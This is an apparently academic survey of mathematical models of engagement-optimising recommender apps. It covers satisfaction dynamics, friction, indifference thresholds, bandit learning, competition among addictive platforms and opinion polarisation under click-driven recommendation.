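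Economists use the same comparison to study national growth. *Monotonicity and Continuity of the Critical Capital Stock in the Dechert-Nishimura Model* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2011) analyses a model in which a country divides its output each period between consumption and next period's capital. Each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the last, so a country with more capital today always chooses to have more tomorrow. The best paths therefore never cross, and each one rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant.

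### States from which both directions are equally good

A one-way path can go up or down, perhaps depending on where it starts. In the growth model, where extra capital is increasingly productive at first and less so later, there can be a critical level of capital. Countries below it run their capital down to zero, while those above it move towards a lasting positive level. Skiba (1978), in *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function*, suggested that such a threshold exists, and Dechert and Nishimura proved it in 1983. In a continuous-time version, Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2019), in *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model*, show that two best paths usually start from the threshold, one leading up and the other down.

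Economists call such a starting point a Skiba state or an indifference state. When the state consists of several numbers, the indifference states can form a curve or surface. *Infinite time horizon spatially distributed optimal control problems with pde2path* (2019) describes how to find them by computer, by calculating the best path to each of two resting points and adjusting the starting state until both paths have the same value.

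For the app in the table, bringing an annoyed user back to 0 in one visit earns 31.6 cents in total, less one cent for each unit she is below 0. Showing her the most annoying item, which earns 20 cents, at every visit until she leaves earns 27.4 cents in total wherever she starts. The two policies earn the same at about −4.2, which is the indifference state. At −4, the app therefore brings her back to 0 with an item that earns only 2 cents, while at −5 it shows her the most annoying item until she leaves. In the basic model everyone starts at 0, but in practice luck or an earlier version of the app could put similar users on opposite sides of the indifference state.

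In the growth model, Akao and colleagues prove that the critical level of capital falls continuously as the discount factor rises. The app's indifference state also falls. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers it from about −4.2 to −13.4, so the app wins back users who are much more annoyed. If γ is below about 0.864, even a contented user at 0 is not worth keeping contented.

Near the line, measuring satisfaction accurately also earns the app little. If the app mistakes a user at −4 for one at −5 and treats her as such from then on, it loses only about 0.2 of the 27.6 cents it could have earned, but her chance of coming back the next day falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

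## Where the user's state settles and how the policy is computed

A path that moves in only one direction either settles or continues forever. Calvano and colleagues work out where it ends when the demand function f is a step function with k jumps. The chance of a visit is constant between jumps and rises at each one, with f taking the higher value at the jump itself. Two jumps, for example, could describe a user who is lapsed, casual or keen, depending on their satisfaction level. The linear trade-off still applies, so item i earns C_R + i and moves the user from x to x + C_E − i.

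In this setting, at least one optimal policy either brings the user to one of the jumps and keeps her there or lets her satisfaction fall without limit.

### Why the state stops only at a jump

Suppose a user visits with probability 0.6 whenever her satisfaction is at least 0 and below 3.6, and the app is keeping her at 2. The app could show her one item that earns 2 cents more than usual and lowers her satisfaction to 0, then keep her at 0. She would visit just as often as before, so the app would come out 2 cents ahead. The same move is profitable from any point inside a range where the visit probability is constant. The app therefore lets satisfaction fall to the lower end of the range and holds it there, because any further fall would make her visit less often.

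Above the highest jump in f, more satisfaction brings no more visits, so the app never keeps raising the user's satisfaction forever. Below the lowest jump, f stays flat no matter how far her satisfaction falls. Wherever the app might hold her satisfaction in that range, it would earn more by letting it fall further, so it runs her down by showing the highest-revenue item at every visit. If the lowest level of f is above zero, as it might be for an app that people need for work, she keeps visiting at that rate however much she comes to dislike the app.

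*Optimal Advertising Expenditure* reaches a closely related result for a firm whose spending changes the rate at which its sales grow or shrink. If advertising pays at all and its marginal returns don't increase, there is a best level of sales, and a firm that reaches it should spend just enough to stay there. The condition on returns doesn't limit the result, because where marginal returns do increase, the firm can switch very rapidly between two levels of spending and get the same change in sales for less money than with a steady budget. The app that alternated between a gift and a long advert benefited from switching in a similar way, although it could switch only once per visit.

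Two assumptions keep the user exactly at the jump. The first is that the app has no closing date. On a known last day, it would show her the most lucrative item, as in the two-day example. The second is that the effects of items are not random. If a joke could fall flat and leave her below the jump, an app would presumably keep her a little above it and give up some revenue at the start.

### What a resting place is worth

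An app that keeps a user at state x for good shows her the item i = C_E at every visit and earns C_R + C_E each time. Its total discounted revenue is the holding value,

U(x) = (C_R + C_E) / (1 − γf̃(x)),

where γ is the discount factor and f̃ the modified demand function, which corrects the chance of a visit for friction and waiting.

A high holding value does not by itself make a state a good place to settle, because the app may have to give up revenue to get the user there. The theorem that turns absences into extra discounting leads to a formula that takes account of both. Let the user start at y₀ = x, and let y₁, y₂, … be her states after each item. The revenue from visit n + 1 has the weight

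Wₙ = γf̃(y₁) · γf̃(y₂) ⋯ γf̃(yₙ), with W₀ = 1,

and the revenue itself is C_R + C_E + yₙ − yₙ₊₁. Total revenue is therefore

J = Σₙ Wₙ(C_R + C_E + yₙ − yₙ₊₁), summed from n = 0.

By the definition of U, the constant C_R + C_E equals (1 − γf̃(yₙ₊₁))U(yₙ₊₁). Multiplied by Wₙ, it becomes (Wₙ − Wₙ₊₁)U(yₙ₊₁). Each later state yₙ also appears twice on its own: with weight −Wₙ₋₁ at the visit when the app moves the user there, and with weight +Wₙ at the next visit. Together these come to −(Wₙ₋₁ − Wₙ)yₙ. Collecting the terms gives

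J = x + Σₙ wₙ[ U(yₙ) − yₙ ], summed from n = 1, with wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ − Wₙ.

The weights wₙ are never negative, and they add up to 1 because W starts at 1 and shrinks to 0. So the app's total revenue equals the starting state plus a weighted average of the net value, U(y) − y, of the states that follow. If we treat 1 − γf̃(y) as the chance that the app's dealings with the user end in state y, then wₙ is the chance that they end right after the nth item, and the weighted average is the expected net value of the state in which they end.

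If the state with the highest net value is within one step of the start, no path can beat going there at once and staying, because the average net value along a path cannot exceed the highest net value of any state.

On a flat stretch U is constant, so net value falls by one for each unit that satisfaction rises, and its peaks are at the jumps. A one-way path that starts at or above the lowest jump and settles at a jump never goes below the lowest jump. For a user who starts there, the app can therefore find the best place to settle by comparing the net values of the jumps, provided the best jump is within one step. The only other check is whether letting her satisfaction fall forever would give a higher total, which is possible because net value keeps growing as y falls below the lowest jump. The total stays finite because the app can lower satisfaction by only K − C_E per visit, and discounting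 shrinks the weights faster than net value grows.

The formula holds for any demand function. When the function is smooth, net value can peak at states where U′(x) = 1. At these states, one more unit of satisfaction would cost the app one cent now and add one cent to the holding value.

### A user with three levels of engagement

In one example from Calvano and colleagues, a user stops using the app when her satisfaction is below 0, visits with probability 0.6 at moderate satisfaction, and visits with probability 0.99 once she is enthusiastic. Suppose the jump from 0.6 to 0.99 happens at a satisfaction of 3.6. Item i earns 1 + i cents and lowers satisfaction by i, where i ranges from −3.6 to 3.6. The discount factor is 0.9, the user starts at 0, and there is no friction.

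| State x | Chance of a visit tomorrow | Holding value U(x) (cents) | Net value U(x) − x (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.60 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 6.40 | 4.60 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 9.91 | 6.31 |

Since the user starts at 0, the net value of each state is also what the app earns by moving her there at once and then keeping her there for as long as she comes. It has three serious options:

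- Running her down earns 4.60 cents from a single item, after which she never returns.
- Holding her at 0 earns 1 cent a visit, worth 6.40 cents in total.
- Investing in her means showing an item that loses 2.60 cents and lifts her to 3.6, where the app holds her. The later visits are worth 8.91 cents today, which leaves 6.31.

The app holds her at 0. No state she can reach has a net value above 6.40, so no other policy does better.

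The investment falls short of being worthwhile by 0.09 cents, about 1.4% of the revenue at stake, so the user's chance of visiting on a given day is 60% instead of 99%. The app would invest if the upper jump were less than 3.51 cents, the difference between the two holding values. The next section covers the same user when friction makes it harder for her to return.

Investing gradually would lower the total. If the app raised her to 1.8 and then to 3.6, the total would drop from 6.31 to 6.04 cents, because about 16% of the weight in the average would fall on the state 1.8, which has a net value of only 4.60 cents. At 1.8 the app has paid for half of the improvement but gets no additional visits.

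### How large the moves are

When a jump is too far away to reach in one visit, the app also has to decide how to split the increase across visits. Suppose the upper jump is at 3 and items can change satisfaction by at most 2. Raising the user from 0 to 3 now takes two visits, and it is worth doing. Raising her by 1 and then by 2 earns 6.67 cents in total, while raising her by 2 and then by 1 earns 6.52. Her chance of visiting tomorrow is 0.6 at both 1 and 2, so the order affects only when the app pays for the larger step, and paying later is cheaper.

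Calvano and colleagues prove the general version by shifting part of a path downwards. Suppose the app takes slightly more revenue at one visit and gives the same amount back at a later one. This slightly lowers every state in between. If none of those states was exactly at a jump, a small enough shift doesn't change the chance of a visit. The app then gains under discounting because it receives the money earlier and returns it later. An optimal path therefore leaves no room for such a shift. Between jumps, a falling path must consist of full steps down, except perhaps the last, and a rising path must consist of full steps up, except perhaps the first.

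The argument fails for a state exactly at a jump, because even a tiny shift would lose visits. The app may therefore take a short step to land on a jump on the way. If the upper jump is again at 3.6, steps are again at most 3.6, and the user starts at 5, the app does best to lower her to 3.6, where she is still almost certain to come back, and then to 0, where it keeps her. This earns 11.39 cents, compared with 11.18 if the app takes the full step first and brings her to 1.4.

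If steps in that example were limited to 2, the app would leave the same user at 3.6 permanently. Moving her to 0 would take two visits, and between them she would be at 1.6, where the app has lost the higher engagement but not yet collected all the revenue it gets in exchange. The app would still keep a user who starts at 0 there, so where a user settles can again depend on where she starts.

Stops at jumps are also why the app doesn't always take the fastest route. If the final jump can be reached in n visits, an optimal policy gets the user there within n + k + 1 visits. When n is 1, the app goes there directly. This is because the weighted average also puts every state in between within reach, so if any of them had a higher net value, the app would have settled there instead.

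A user whose satisfaction falls for ever may also spend a visit at a jump in her visit probability first, so the published lemma that the app shows her the highest-revenue item from the start is not quite right. Suppose a user is certain to visit at −5 or above and visits with probability 5/9 below that, with full friction, a discount factor of 0.9, and items that earn 1 + i cents for i between −8 and 8. Showing her the 9-cent item from the start earns 18 cents. The app can instead show a 6-cent item that brings her exactly to −5, which guarantees one more visit, and start showing the 9-cent item then. This earns 6 + 0.9 × 18 = 22.2 cents, which is also more than holding her at −5 (15 cents) or at 0 (10 cents). The lemma is correct from the last such stop onwards.

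### Computing the policy

Satisfaction can take any value, so a general-purpose method would have to approximate the Bellman equation over a fine grid of states. The results above reduce the problem to the k jumps and the starting state 0. Calvano and colleagues give a dynamic programme that treats falling and rising paths separately.

For falling paths, the programme starts at the lowest jump and works up to 0. At the lowest jump, the app can only stay or keep pushing the user's state down. At the next jump up, it can also move to the lowest jump and follow the best path already found from there. For rising paths, the programme starts at the highest jump, where the only option is to stay, and works down to 0. At each lower jump, it compares staying with moving to each of the higher jumps. The optimal path is the better of the best falling and rising paths from 0.

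To value a move between two jumps, a subroutine follows the pattern of full steps and one short step and adds up the discounted revenue. The printed version gets the short step on a rising path wrong, because with C_E = 0 that step would lower the user's satisfaction. The separation into two halves works because optimal paths never reverse direction. In the three-level example with steps of up to 3.6, the programme values the state 3.6 at 9.91 cents, although a user who started there would be worth 10 cents because the app would bring her down to 0. The 0.09-cent difference doesn't matter for a user who has just been raised to 3.6, because an optimal path would not take her back down.

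With k jumps there are at most about k²/2 pairs to compare, so the stated running time is of order k². This counts each comparison as a single operation, even though the subroutine goes through the visits one by one. If every gap between neighbouring jumps takes one visit to cross, adding up each journey separately takes time of order k³. Sharing work between comparisons can bring this back to order k². All falling paths from one jump begin with the same full steps, and all rising paths to one jump end with the same full steps, so one pass can cover a whole group of comparisons.

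An app that knows its users' demand functions can therefore compute the policy in moments, even if those functions are smooth, by approximating each one with a step function of a few hundred steps.

### Very satisfied and very dissatisfied users

Planning ahead gains the app little when the user's state is far from every jump. In the three-level example, the app shows the most annoying item to a user at 7.2 or above, because she will still be at 3.6 or higher afterwards. It also shows that item to any user who starts below −1.8, because winning her back would lose more than it gained.

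Calvano and colleagues prove a version of this without the staircase or the linear trade-off. For any small amount ε, showing the highest-revenue item at the next visit costs the app at most ε in total revenue if the user's satisfaction is high enough or low enough. The proof assumes only that the effects of items don't vary too wildly. The value V(x) never falls as satisfaction rises, and it cannot exceed the revenue from a user who is always present and always sees the most lucrative item. A curve that never falls and stays within fixed limits must flatten out at both ends. Where it is flat, making the user a little more or less satisfied hardly changes her value to the app.

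An app that follows such a policy gives its most devoted and most disaffected users the same content. The devoted users will come back anyway, and one good experience would make no difference to the disaffected ones. The app chooses content most carefully for users whose engagement depends on the next few items. The result for devoted users depends heavily on the assumption that satisfaction accumulates without fading. If it faded by a fixed percentage at each visit, it might never rise high enough for the app to neglect anyone safely.

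### Learning when the demand functions are unknown

The operator of a real app does not know where the jumps are. In the learning problem of Calvano and colleagues, the operator serves N users in turn and sees only the total revenue from each before choosing a policy for the next. Even with a discount factor of 0.9 per day, that total takes weeks to come in, so an operator who had to wait for it between users would learn very slowly. The demand functions can differ from user to user and come in any order, even the least helpful one. They only have to be constant below −m and above m, for some m.

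The usual measure of such a method is regret, which is the revenue the app would have earned by using the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, for all N users, minus the revenue it actually collected.

In the version with three items, the two that change satisfaction do so by one step up or down, so the user's state is always a whole number of steps from 0. The candidate policies either bring her to one of these points and keep her there, or keep lowering her satisfaction. There are only about 2m/(K − C_E) of them, where K − C_E is the length of a step, so the app can treat each policy as one arm of a bandit. It chooses among them with a method from Gergely Neu's *Explore no more* (2015), which picks policies at random but favours those that have done well. The method divides each result by the probability of picking that policy, so that rarely picked policies are judged fairly, and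 adds a small constant to the probability so that a single unlucky result doesn't distort the estimate. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees also set aside a share of the trials for picking arms purely at random, which Neu showed to be unnecessary.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

M · √( N · (m/K) · log(m/(Kδ)) ),

where M is the most that one user can bring in. Regret grows with the square root of N, so the average loss per user shrinks towards zero. After 100 times as many users, the guaranteed limit on it is a tenth as large.

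The proof assumes that a one-way path is best for a mixed group of users if it is best for each kind of user alone, which isn't always true. One counterexample has two equally common kinds of user, full friction, a discount factor of 0.9 and items that earn 0.8, 1 or 1.2 cents while changing satisfaction by +0.2, 0 or −0.2. Loyal users always return if their satisfaction is at least 0. Fragile users return with probability 1/3 if theirs is at least 0.2, and never otherwise. Holding one user of each kind at 0 earns a total of 11.00 cents, raising both to 0.2 and holding them there earns 11.03, and moving them back and forth between 0 and 0.2 earns 11.05. Raising satisfaction is worthwhile at the first visit, when half of the users are fragile, but most of those who remain later are loyal and would return anyway.

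The repair is easy for three items. A policy that depends only on the current state either moves one way, stays, or alternates between two neighbouring points. Adding the alternating policies roughly doubles the list of candidates, and regret still grows with the square root of N.

When the app can choose from a continuous range of items, the list of possible policies is infinite, and the app learns with the short list anyway. It may then have to keep users up to one full step more satisfied than the ideal policy would. That extra satisfaction costs at most K − C_E cents per user, and the app can always earn C_R + K cents from a user at her first visit. From this, Calvano and colleagues derive a guarantee that the app collects at least the fraction

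(C_R + K) / (C_R − C_E + 2K)

of what the best single policy would earn, less a regret that again grows with the square root of N. The fraction is never below one half. It is 0.56 with the figures of the three-level example and 0.86 if items can change revenue by no more than 0.2 cents in either direction. The derivation uses the same assumption about mixed groups, however, and here adding a few alternating policies does not repair it, because users could move among infinitely many states. The guarantee is therefore secure when all users share one unknown demand function, but it needs a new argument when they differ.

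## How the difficulty of returning changes what the app aims for

Friction makes a user worth less to an app, because she is less likely to come back after staying away for a day. But it can also lead the app to keep her more satisfied, as Calvano and colleagues show with the three-level user from the previous section. The effect depends on how engaged she already is and how strong the app's content is. With different values for these, friction leads the app to let her satisfaction fall instead.

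### The same user with and without friction

The three-level user starts at 0, where she visits with probability 0.6, and a single item can raise her to 3.6, where the probability jumps to 0.99. With the same items and discount factor as before, the app's three options earn these totals, in cents:

| Policy | No friction (c = 0) | c = 0.5 | Full friction (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run her down | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
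| Hold her at 0 | 6.40 | 5.07 | 2.17 |
| Raise her to 3.6 and hold her there | 6.31 | 6.24 | 5.57 |

Without friction, the app holds the user's state at 0, where she visits on 60% of days. With full friction, it raises her state to 3.6 and holds it there, where she has a 99% chance of visiting the next day. Even so, the app's total revenue falls from 6.40 to 5.57 cents.

Friction reduces the app's revenue far more when a user's satisfaction is held at 0 than at 3.6. A user who stays each day with probability 0.6 and never returns after an absence makes 2.5 visits on average, while one who stays with probability 0.99 makes 100. Full friction costs the app 4.23 cents in discounted revenue if it holds the user's satisfaction at 0, but only 0.74 cents if it holds it at 3.6. The app avoids most of the loss by paying to raise her satisfaction.

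Very little friction is enough to change the policy here, because the two best options were almost tied. The app switches when c reaches about 0.05, where an absent user at 0 has a 57% chance of returning each day instead of 60%.

Full friction increases use only temporarily, despite the rise from 60% to 99%. The 99% is the chance that a user who visited today visits again tomorrow, and once she misses a day she never returns. Calvano and colleagues calculate that she makes at least 63.4 visits on average in the first 100 days, against at most 60.4 for the user at 0. That lead disappears after about 111 days, and over a full year she makes about 97 visits against 219. With c = 0.5, the increase lasts. A user at 3.6 visits on about 98% of days in the long run, and the app earns only 0.16 cents less than it did without friction.

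### How sensitive the app's revenue is to satisfaction

Economists measure how strongly buyers react to prices by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price changes by 1%. The counterpart in this model is the proportional change in the chance of a visit when satisfaction rises by one unit, which is the derivative of log f(x). (Strictly speaking, this is a semi-elasticity, because satisfaction changes by a unit and not by a percentage.)

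This ordinary elasticity ignores the visits that come late. Calvano and colleagues therefore define the modified demand elasticity as the derivative of log f̃(x), where f̃ is the modified demand function. Differentiating the compact formula for f̃ shows how the two are related:

d/dx log f̃(x) = [ (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γ(1 − c)f(x)) ] · d/dx log f(x).

With full friction, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the two elasticities are equal. With no friction, it is only 0.11 for a user with f = 0.9 when γ = 0.9. If this user becomes 1% more likely to visit tomorrow, f̃ rises by only 0.11%, because most of the visits gained tomorrow would otherwise have happened a day or two later. Greater friction always raises the modified elasticity, and does so most for highly engaged users. Moving from no friction to full friction multiplies it by 1 + γf / (1 − γ), which is 9.1 for the user above but only 1.9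 for a user with f = 0.1.

The app, however, cares about revenue. To decide whether to pay for more satisfaction, it has to know how steeply the holding value U(x) rises with x. If every visit at a constant state earns one cent, the slope is a product of three factors:

U′(x) = U(x)² · γf̃(x) · d/dx log f̃(x).

The first is the square of the holding value, the second is the effective discount factor for the next visit, and the third is the modified elasticity. Friction reduces the first two and raises the third. The table shows the result for two states in which one more unit of satisfaction raises the chance of a visit by 1% of its current level, again with γ = 0.9.

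| Chance of a visit, f | Friction | U² | γf̃ | Modified elasticity | Slope of U (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 82.8 | 0.89 | 0.0011 | 0.081 |
| 0.9 | full | 27.7 | 0.81 | 0.0100 | 0.224 |
| 0.3 | none | 13.7 | 0.73 | 0.0027 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | full | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.0100 | 0.005 |

For the engaged user, the ninefold rise in elasticity outweighs the other two factors, so extra satisfaction becomes almost three times as valuable to the app. For the less engaged user, extra satisfaction loses four fifths of its value, because she will probably leave within a few days and a slightly higher chance of a visit adds little revenue.

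Calvano and colleagues call the rise in elasticity the sole mechanism by which friction increases engagement. That is true of this way of splitting the slope, but elasticity rises for both users in the table, so its rise alone is not enough to predict what the app will do. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the slope is steeper under full friction than without friction only where f is above about 0.76. The general threshold is (1 − √(1 − γ)) / γ, which rises to 0.91 when γ is 0.99. It rises because a more patient app loses a longer stream of revenue when a user leaves for good, and only a very engaged user can be kept for most of that time.

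A small increase in friction can have a different effect from a large one. When friction is c, adding a little more steepens the holding value wherever (2 − γc)f is greater than 1. At f = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, this holds until c reaches about 0.37, after which more friction flattens the holding value.

### A user whose engagement rises smoothly

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a visit follows the logistic curve f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which is S-shaped and passes through 0.5 at x = 0. As before, item i earns 1 + i cents and lowers satisfaction by i, and γ = 0.9. On a smooth curve, the app can settle only where U′(x) = 1, as the previous section explained.

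The slope of the logistic curve is f(1 − f), so the condition becomes

- without friction: 9f(1 − f) = 1, and
- with full friction: 0.9f(1 − f) / (1 − 0.9f)² = 1.

Each equation has two solutions. The app can settle at the higher level of engagement, which is f = 0.873 without friction and f = 0.986 with full friction. The lower solution, f = 0.127 without friction and f = 0.593 with full friction, is a local minimum of the net value U(x) − x. Below it, a small cut in the user's satisfaction brings in more revenue than it takes from the holding value. Full friction therefore raises the level at which the app keeps an engaged user and greatly widens the range in which a small cut is profitable.

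On a logistic curve, both changes occur because friction shifts the whole holding-value curve to the right by ln(1 / (1 − γc)), which is 2.30 under full friction. For the app, it is as if the user had lost 2.30 units of satisfaction. The state at which the app can settle therefore rises from 1.92 to 4.23, while the holding value there stays at 8.85 cents. The app gets the same future revenue but has to pay 2.30 cents more to reach it.

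Whether the app earns more by lowering a user's satisfaction depends on how much each item can change it. If a user starts at 0 under full friction and no item can change her satisfaction by more than 1, the app earns more by raising it: 3.41 cents if it raises her to 4.23 over five visits, compared with 2.54 cents if it lowers her satisfaction. This is true even though f = 0.5 is in the range where a small reduction in satisfaction increases earnings. The slope condition that defines this range compares only nearby states, so it doesn't account for the gain from a large increase.

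Now suppose that items can change satisfaction by up to 4.23. The app can raise her satisfaction to the target in a single visit, earning 4.63 cents in total. But a single item can also earn 5.23 cents immediately, and the app lowers her satisfaction because doing so earns 5.30 cents in total. Without friction, it would have raised her satisfaction to 1.92 in both versions.

### When friction raises satisfaction and when it lowers it

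Calvano and colleagues prove that, for the three-level user, thresholds can be chosen so that the best policy keeps her strictly more satisfied from the second state onwards when friction is higher. Their proof sets the lower threshold at her starting state and the upper one just far enough away that holding her is slightly better than investing in her when friction is lower.

In some cases, full friction makes the app switch from holding the user to investing in her only for a narrow range of thresholds. If the lower threshold is at 0 and items can move her exactly as far as the upper one, the app switches only when the distance between them is about 3.51 to 4.09. At shorter distances, it invests in her even without friction. At a distance of 4.5, without friction, the app holds her at 0 and earns 6.40 cents. Under full friction, it runs her down and earns 5.50 cents, whereas investing would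 earn 4.67 and holding 2.17.

The published proof also works only if friction starts low. At c = 0.5, holding her at 0 beats investing only if the upper threshold is more than 4.77 away. With items of that strength, the app earns at least 5.77 cents by running her down and 5.07 cents by holding her. It therefore never chooses to hold her, so higher friction cannot move it from holding to investing.

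A second result covers general visit probabilities p₁ at the middle level and p₂ at the top, and compares no friction with full friction. It gives two conditions that together are meant to guarantee a suitable pair of thresholds:

- h(p₂) > h(p₁), where h(p) = 1 / (1 − γp) − γp / (1 − γ), and
- p₂ − p₁ is smaller than both (1 − γ) / (γ(1 − γp₁)) and (1 − γ) / (2γ(1 − γp₂)).

For a user held at visit probability p, full friction costs the app 1 − h(p) cents, so the condition on h requires this loss to be smaller at the top level than at the middle one. For the three-level user, the loss is 0.74 cents at the top level and 4.23 cents at the middle one. The loss is zero at p = 0, because she never comes back with or without friction, and at p = 1, because she is never away. With γ = 0.9, the loss is largest at p = 0.76, which is also the threshold for the slope.

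The condition on p₂ − p₁ is meant to stop the app from running the user down. It is not necessary, since the three-level user violates it, with a gap of 0.39 against a limit of 0.24. It also doesn't always prevent the app from running the user down. With p₁ = 0.64 and p₂ = 0.9, both conditions hold, but under full friction the app in the proof's construction earns 3.34 cents by running the user down and only 2.92 cents by investing. The claim still holds in this case if the lower threshold is somewhat below the user's starting state.

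If engagement is low at both levels of satisfaction, friction can have the opposite effect, making the app give up on a user it would otherwise invest in. Suppose a user visits with probability 0.3 at moderate satisfaction and 0.6 at high satisfaction, and the upper level is 2 units away. Without friction, the app earns 4.40 cents by investing in her, compared with 3.70 by keeping her where she is. With full friction, investing would earn 0.17 cents and keeping her where she is would earn 1.37, so the app instead shows her one annoying item, which earns 3.00 cents, and loses her.

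### A guarantee for valuable and responsive users

Calvano and colleagues also look for conditions under which any app would keep a user reasonably satisfied, whatever the shape of its demand function. They choose a level of satisfaction x* and a small share δ, such as 5%. Their theorem concerns users from whom the best policy earns at least

C · log(1/γ) / (δ · e(x*)),

where e(x*) is the modified elasticity at x* and C is a constant that depends on the catalogue. With such a user, no optimal policy leaves her at or below x* for a share δ or more of her visits in the long run. The more strongly she responds to satisfaction, the less valuable she has to be.

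The proof takes a policy that breaks this rule and constructs a better one. Under the new policy, the app first shows pleasing items until the user's satisfaction has risen by a fixed amount. It then follows the old policy as if her satisfaction had not risen, which keeps her satisfaction at least that much higher from then on. At every visit where she would have been near x*, her chance of coming back soon is now greater by some factor. These factors multiply over many visits, while the cost of the pleasing items stays fixed, so the improvement outweighs the cost if the old policy earned enough in total. A separate step rules out policies that keep her far below x*, because she would visit too rarely to bring in that much revenue.

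This is only partly reassuring, because the theorem does not give a usable value for C, so a company could not apply it to an actual user. "Valuable" also cannot simply mean that advertisers pay more, because if every item earned ten times as much, the best policy would stay the same and C would have to be ten times larger. The more general version in the paper's appendix adds a requirement on total revenue. The proof also assumes that the chance of a visit never drops below some positive number, which excludes both the three-level user and the logistic one.

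The condition is also only sufficient, so the app may still keep a user who doesn't meet it satisfied. Calvano and colleagues leave finding tight conditions as an open problem.

### Rival apps as a source of friction

In the Instagram example from Calvano and colleagues, rival apps start to show more addictive content, which raises friction from 0 to 0.5. A user visits Instagram with probability 0.6 if her interest is between 0 and 6, with probability 0.9 if it is above that, and never if it is below 0. An item that lowers her interest by i earns Instagram 1 + i cents, where i can range from −6 to 6, and Instagram's discount factor is 0.95. Before the rivals change, Instagram earns 12.4 cents by keeping her interest at 0, slightly more than the 12.1 cents it would earn by raising it to 6.

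After the change, Instagram earns 9.4 cents by holding her at 0 and 10.7 cents by raising her to 6, so it raises her. In the long run, she visits on about 82% of days, up from 60%, despite fiercer competition for her time. If Instagram had kept her at 0, she would have visited on about 43% of days. The result also holds if the rivals' new content puts people off opening those apps, which could make users up to five percentage points more likely to stay on Instagram.

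The app might make this change by showing fewer adverts, but the paper also labels the upper level "addicted", and the user may or may not be better off there. The model also holds the rivals' behaviour fixed. By holding on to its users, Instagram would increase friction for the other apps, which might respond by investing in their own users or by running them down. Calvano and colleagues leave open when friction would still have this effect if several apps chose their content strategically.

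Two models of such markets suggest that the answer depends on the users, though neither includes accumulated satisfaction or delayed returns. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models companies that choose how addictive to make their apps. More addictive features make an app less attractive to join, but make a user who has joined want to spend more time on it. If her time is very scarce, a monopolist doesn't need these features, because she already spends all the time she has on its app. Two competing companies both add them to take time from each other, and she is worse off. If she has plenty of time, a monopolist makes its app so addictive that she is barely willing to join. Competition limits this, because she can refuse one app and keep using the other. If she could join only one app, competition would remove the addictive features altogether.

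How much harmful content an app shows also depends on its mix of users. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant app and a weaker entrant, both of which can show harmful content that keeps people on the app for longer. Only some users, the careful ones, take the harm into account when they choose an app. If they all move to the entrant, the dominant app can no longer lose them by showing harmful content, so it shows its remaining users as much as it can. In any given market, users are better off when everyone joins the dominant app than in any other equilibrium. Compared with a monopoly, competition doesn't change users' welfare if careful users are rare. If the dominant app has a large enough advantage, competition harms users when an intermediate share of them are careful and helps them when most are.

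## When the content changes what the user prefers or believes

So far the app's content has changed the user's satisfaction but not her tastes. If content can also change what she likes or believes, the app can raise engagement by shifting her towards the items it has, as well as by finding items that suit her. Strong, settled views also make a user easier to serve, because the app can predict what she will click.

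An app can have this effect without planning ahead. It is enough to keep repeating whatever got clicks before.

### One opinion and two kinds of article

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a reader of a news service that carries articles for and against some policy. Her opinion x lies between −1 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly in favour), and she starts at x₀. Each article has a position p, which is either −1 or 1. After seeing the headline, she moves to

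x′ = a·x₀ + b·x + s·p,

where the weights a, b and s add up to 1. The first pulls her back to her original opinion, the second is inertia, and the third is the influence of the news.

She clicks on the article with probability ½ + ½xp. At x = 0.6, for example, she clicks on 80% of favourable articles and 20% of unfavourable ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes. Headlines shift her opinion whether or not she clicks, and favourable and unfavourable ones shift it equally, so a balanced supply of news would not push her to either side. Her bias affects her opinion only because the recommender uses her clicks to select articles.

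The recommender tracks the share of clicks that each position has received. It shows the position with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, in case the user's interests have changed. It has no model of her opinion and does not plan ahead.

In simulations, one position soon dominates. The reader's average opinion then approaches

(a·x₀ ± s(1 − 2ε)) / (a + s),

with a plus sign if favourable articles dominate and a minus sign if unfavourable ones do. Take a reader who starts mildly in favour, at x₀ = 0.3, with a = s = 0.15, b = 0.7 and ε = 0.05. Under random news, her opinion would average 0.15 and she would click on half of the articles. If favourable articles dominate, she ends up at 0.6 and clicks on 77%. If some early clicks happen to go the other way, she can end up at −0.3 and click on 63.5%. She is then as firmly against the policy as she was originally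 for it, and the recommender has no reason to change course, because unfavourable articles now get more clicks.

A recommender that modelled how her opinion responds to news might not leave her there. Suppose it shows her only favourable articles from then on. She ignores most of them at first, but her opinion rises towards 0.65, where she clicks on 82.5% of them. With a discount factor of 0.9 per article, this yields 6.97 discounted clicks, against 6.68 from showing her only unfavourable articles. If the discount factor is below about 0.87, leaving her on the unfavourable side yields more. Above that, the app gets more discounted clicks by returning her to her original side, where she ends up with a much stronger view than she started with.

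Readers with strong opinions are harder to bring to the opposite view. With a = 0.2, s = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formula allows both outcomes only if the reader's initial opinion x₀ is between −0.45 and 0.45, and the simulations agree closely. A reader outside that range gets mostly articles from her own side, and her view becomes more extreme unless it was already above 0.9 or below −0.9.

### Trading clicks against drift

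Rossi and colleagues find that recommendations which win more clicks also move opinions further. Raising ε makes the news more random and weakens both effects. For a reader who starts out neutral and has a = s, the formulas give:

| Share of articles from the less successful side, ε | Long-run opinion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 or −0.45 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.35 or −0.35 | 62% |
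| 0.25 | 0.25 or −0.25 | 56% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

For this reader, the gain in clicks over random news is the square of the shift in opinion, so halving the shift cuts the gain by three quarters. For any given reader, the relationship between the gain and the shift does not depend on ε, so changing the amount of randomness cannot get the app more clicks for the same shift in opinion.

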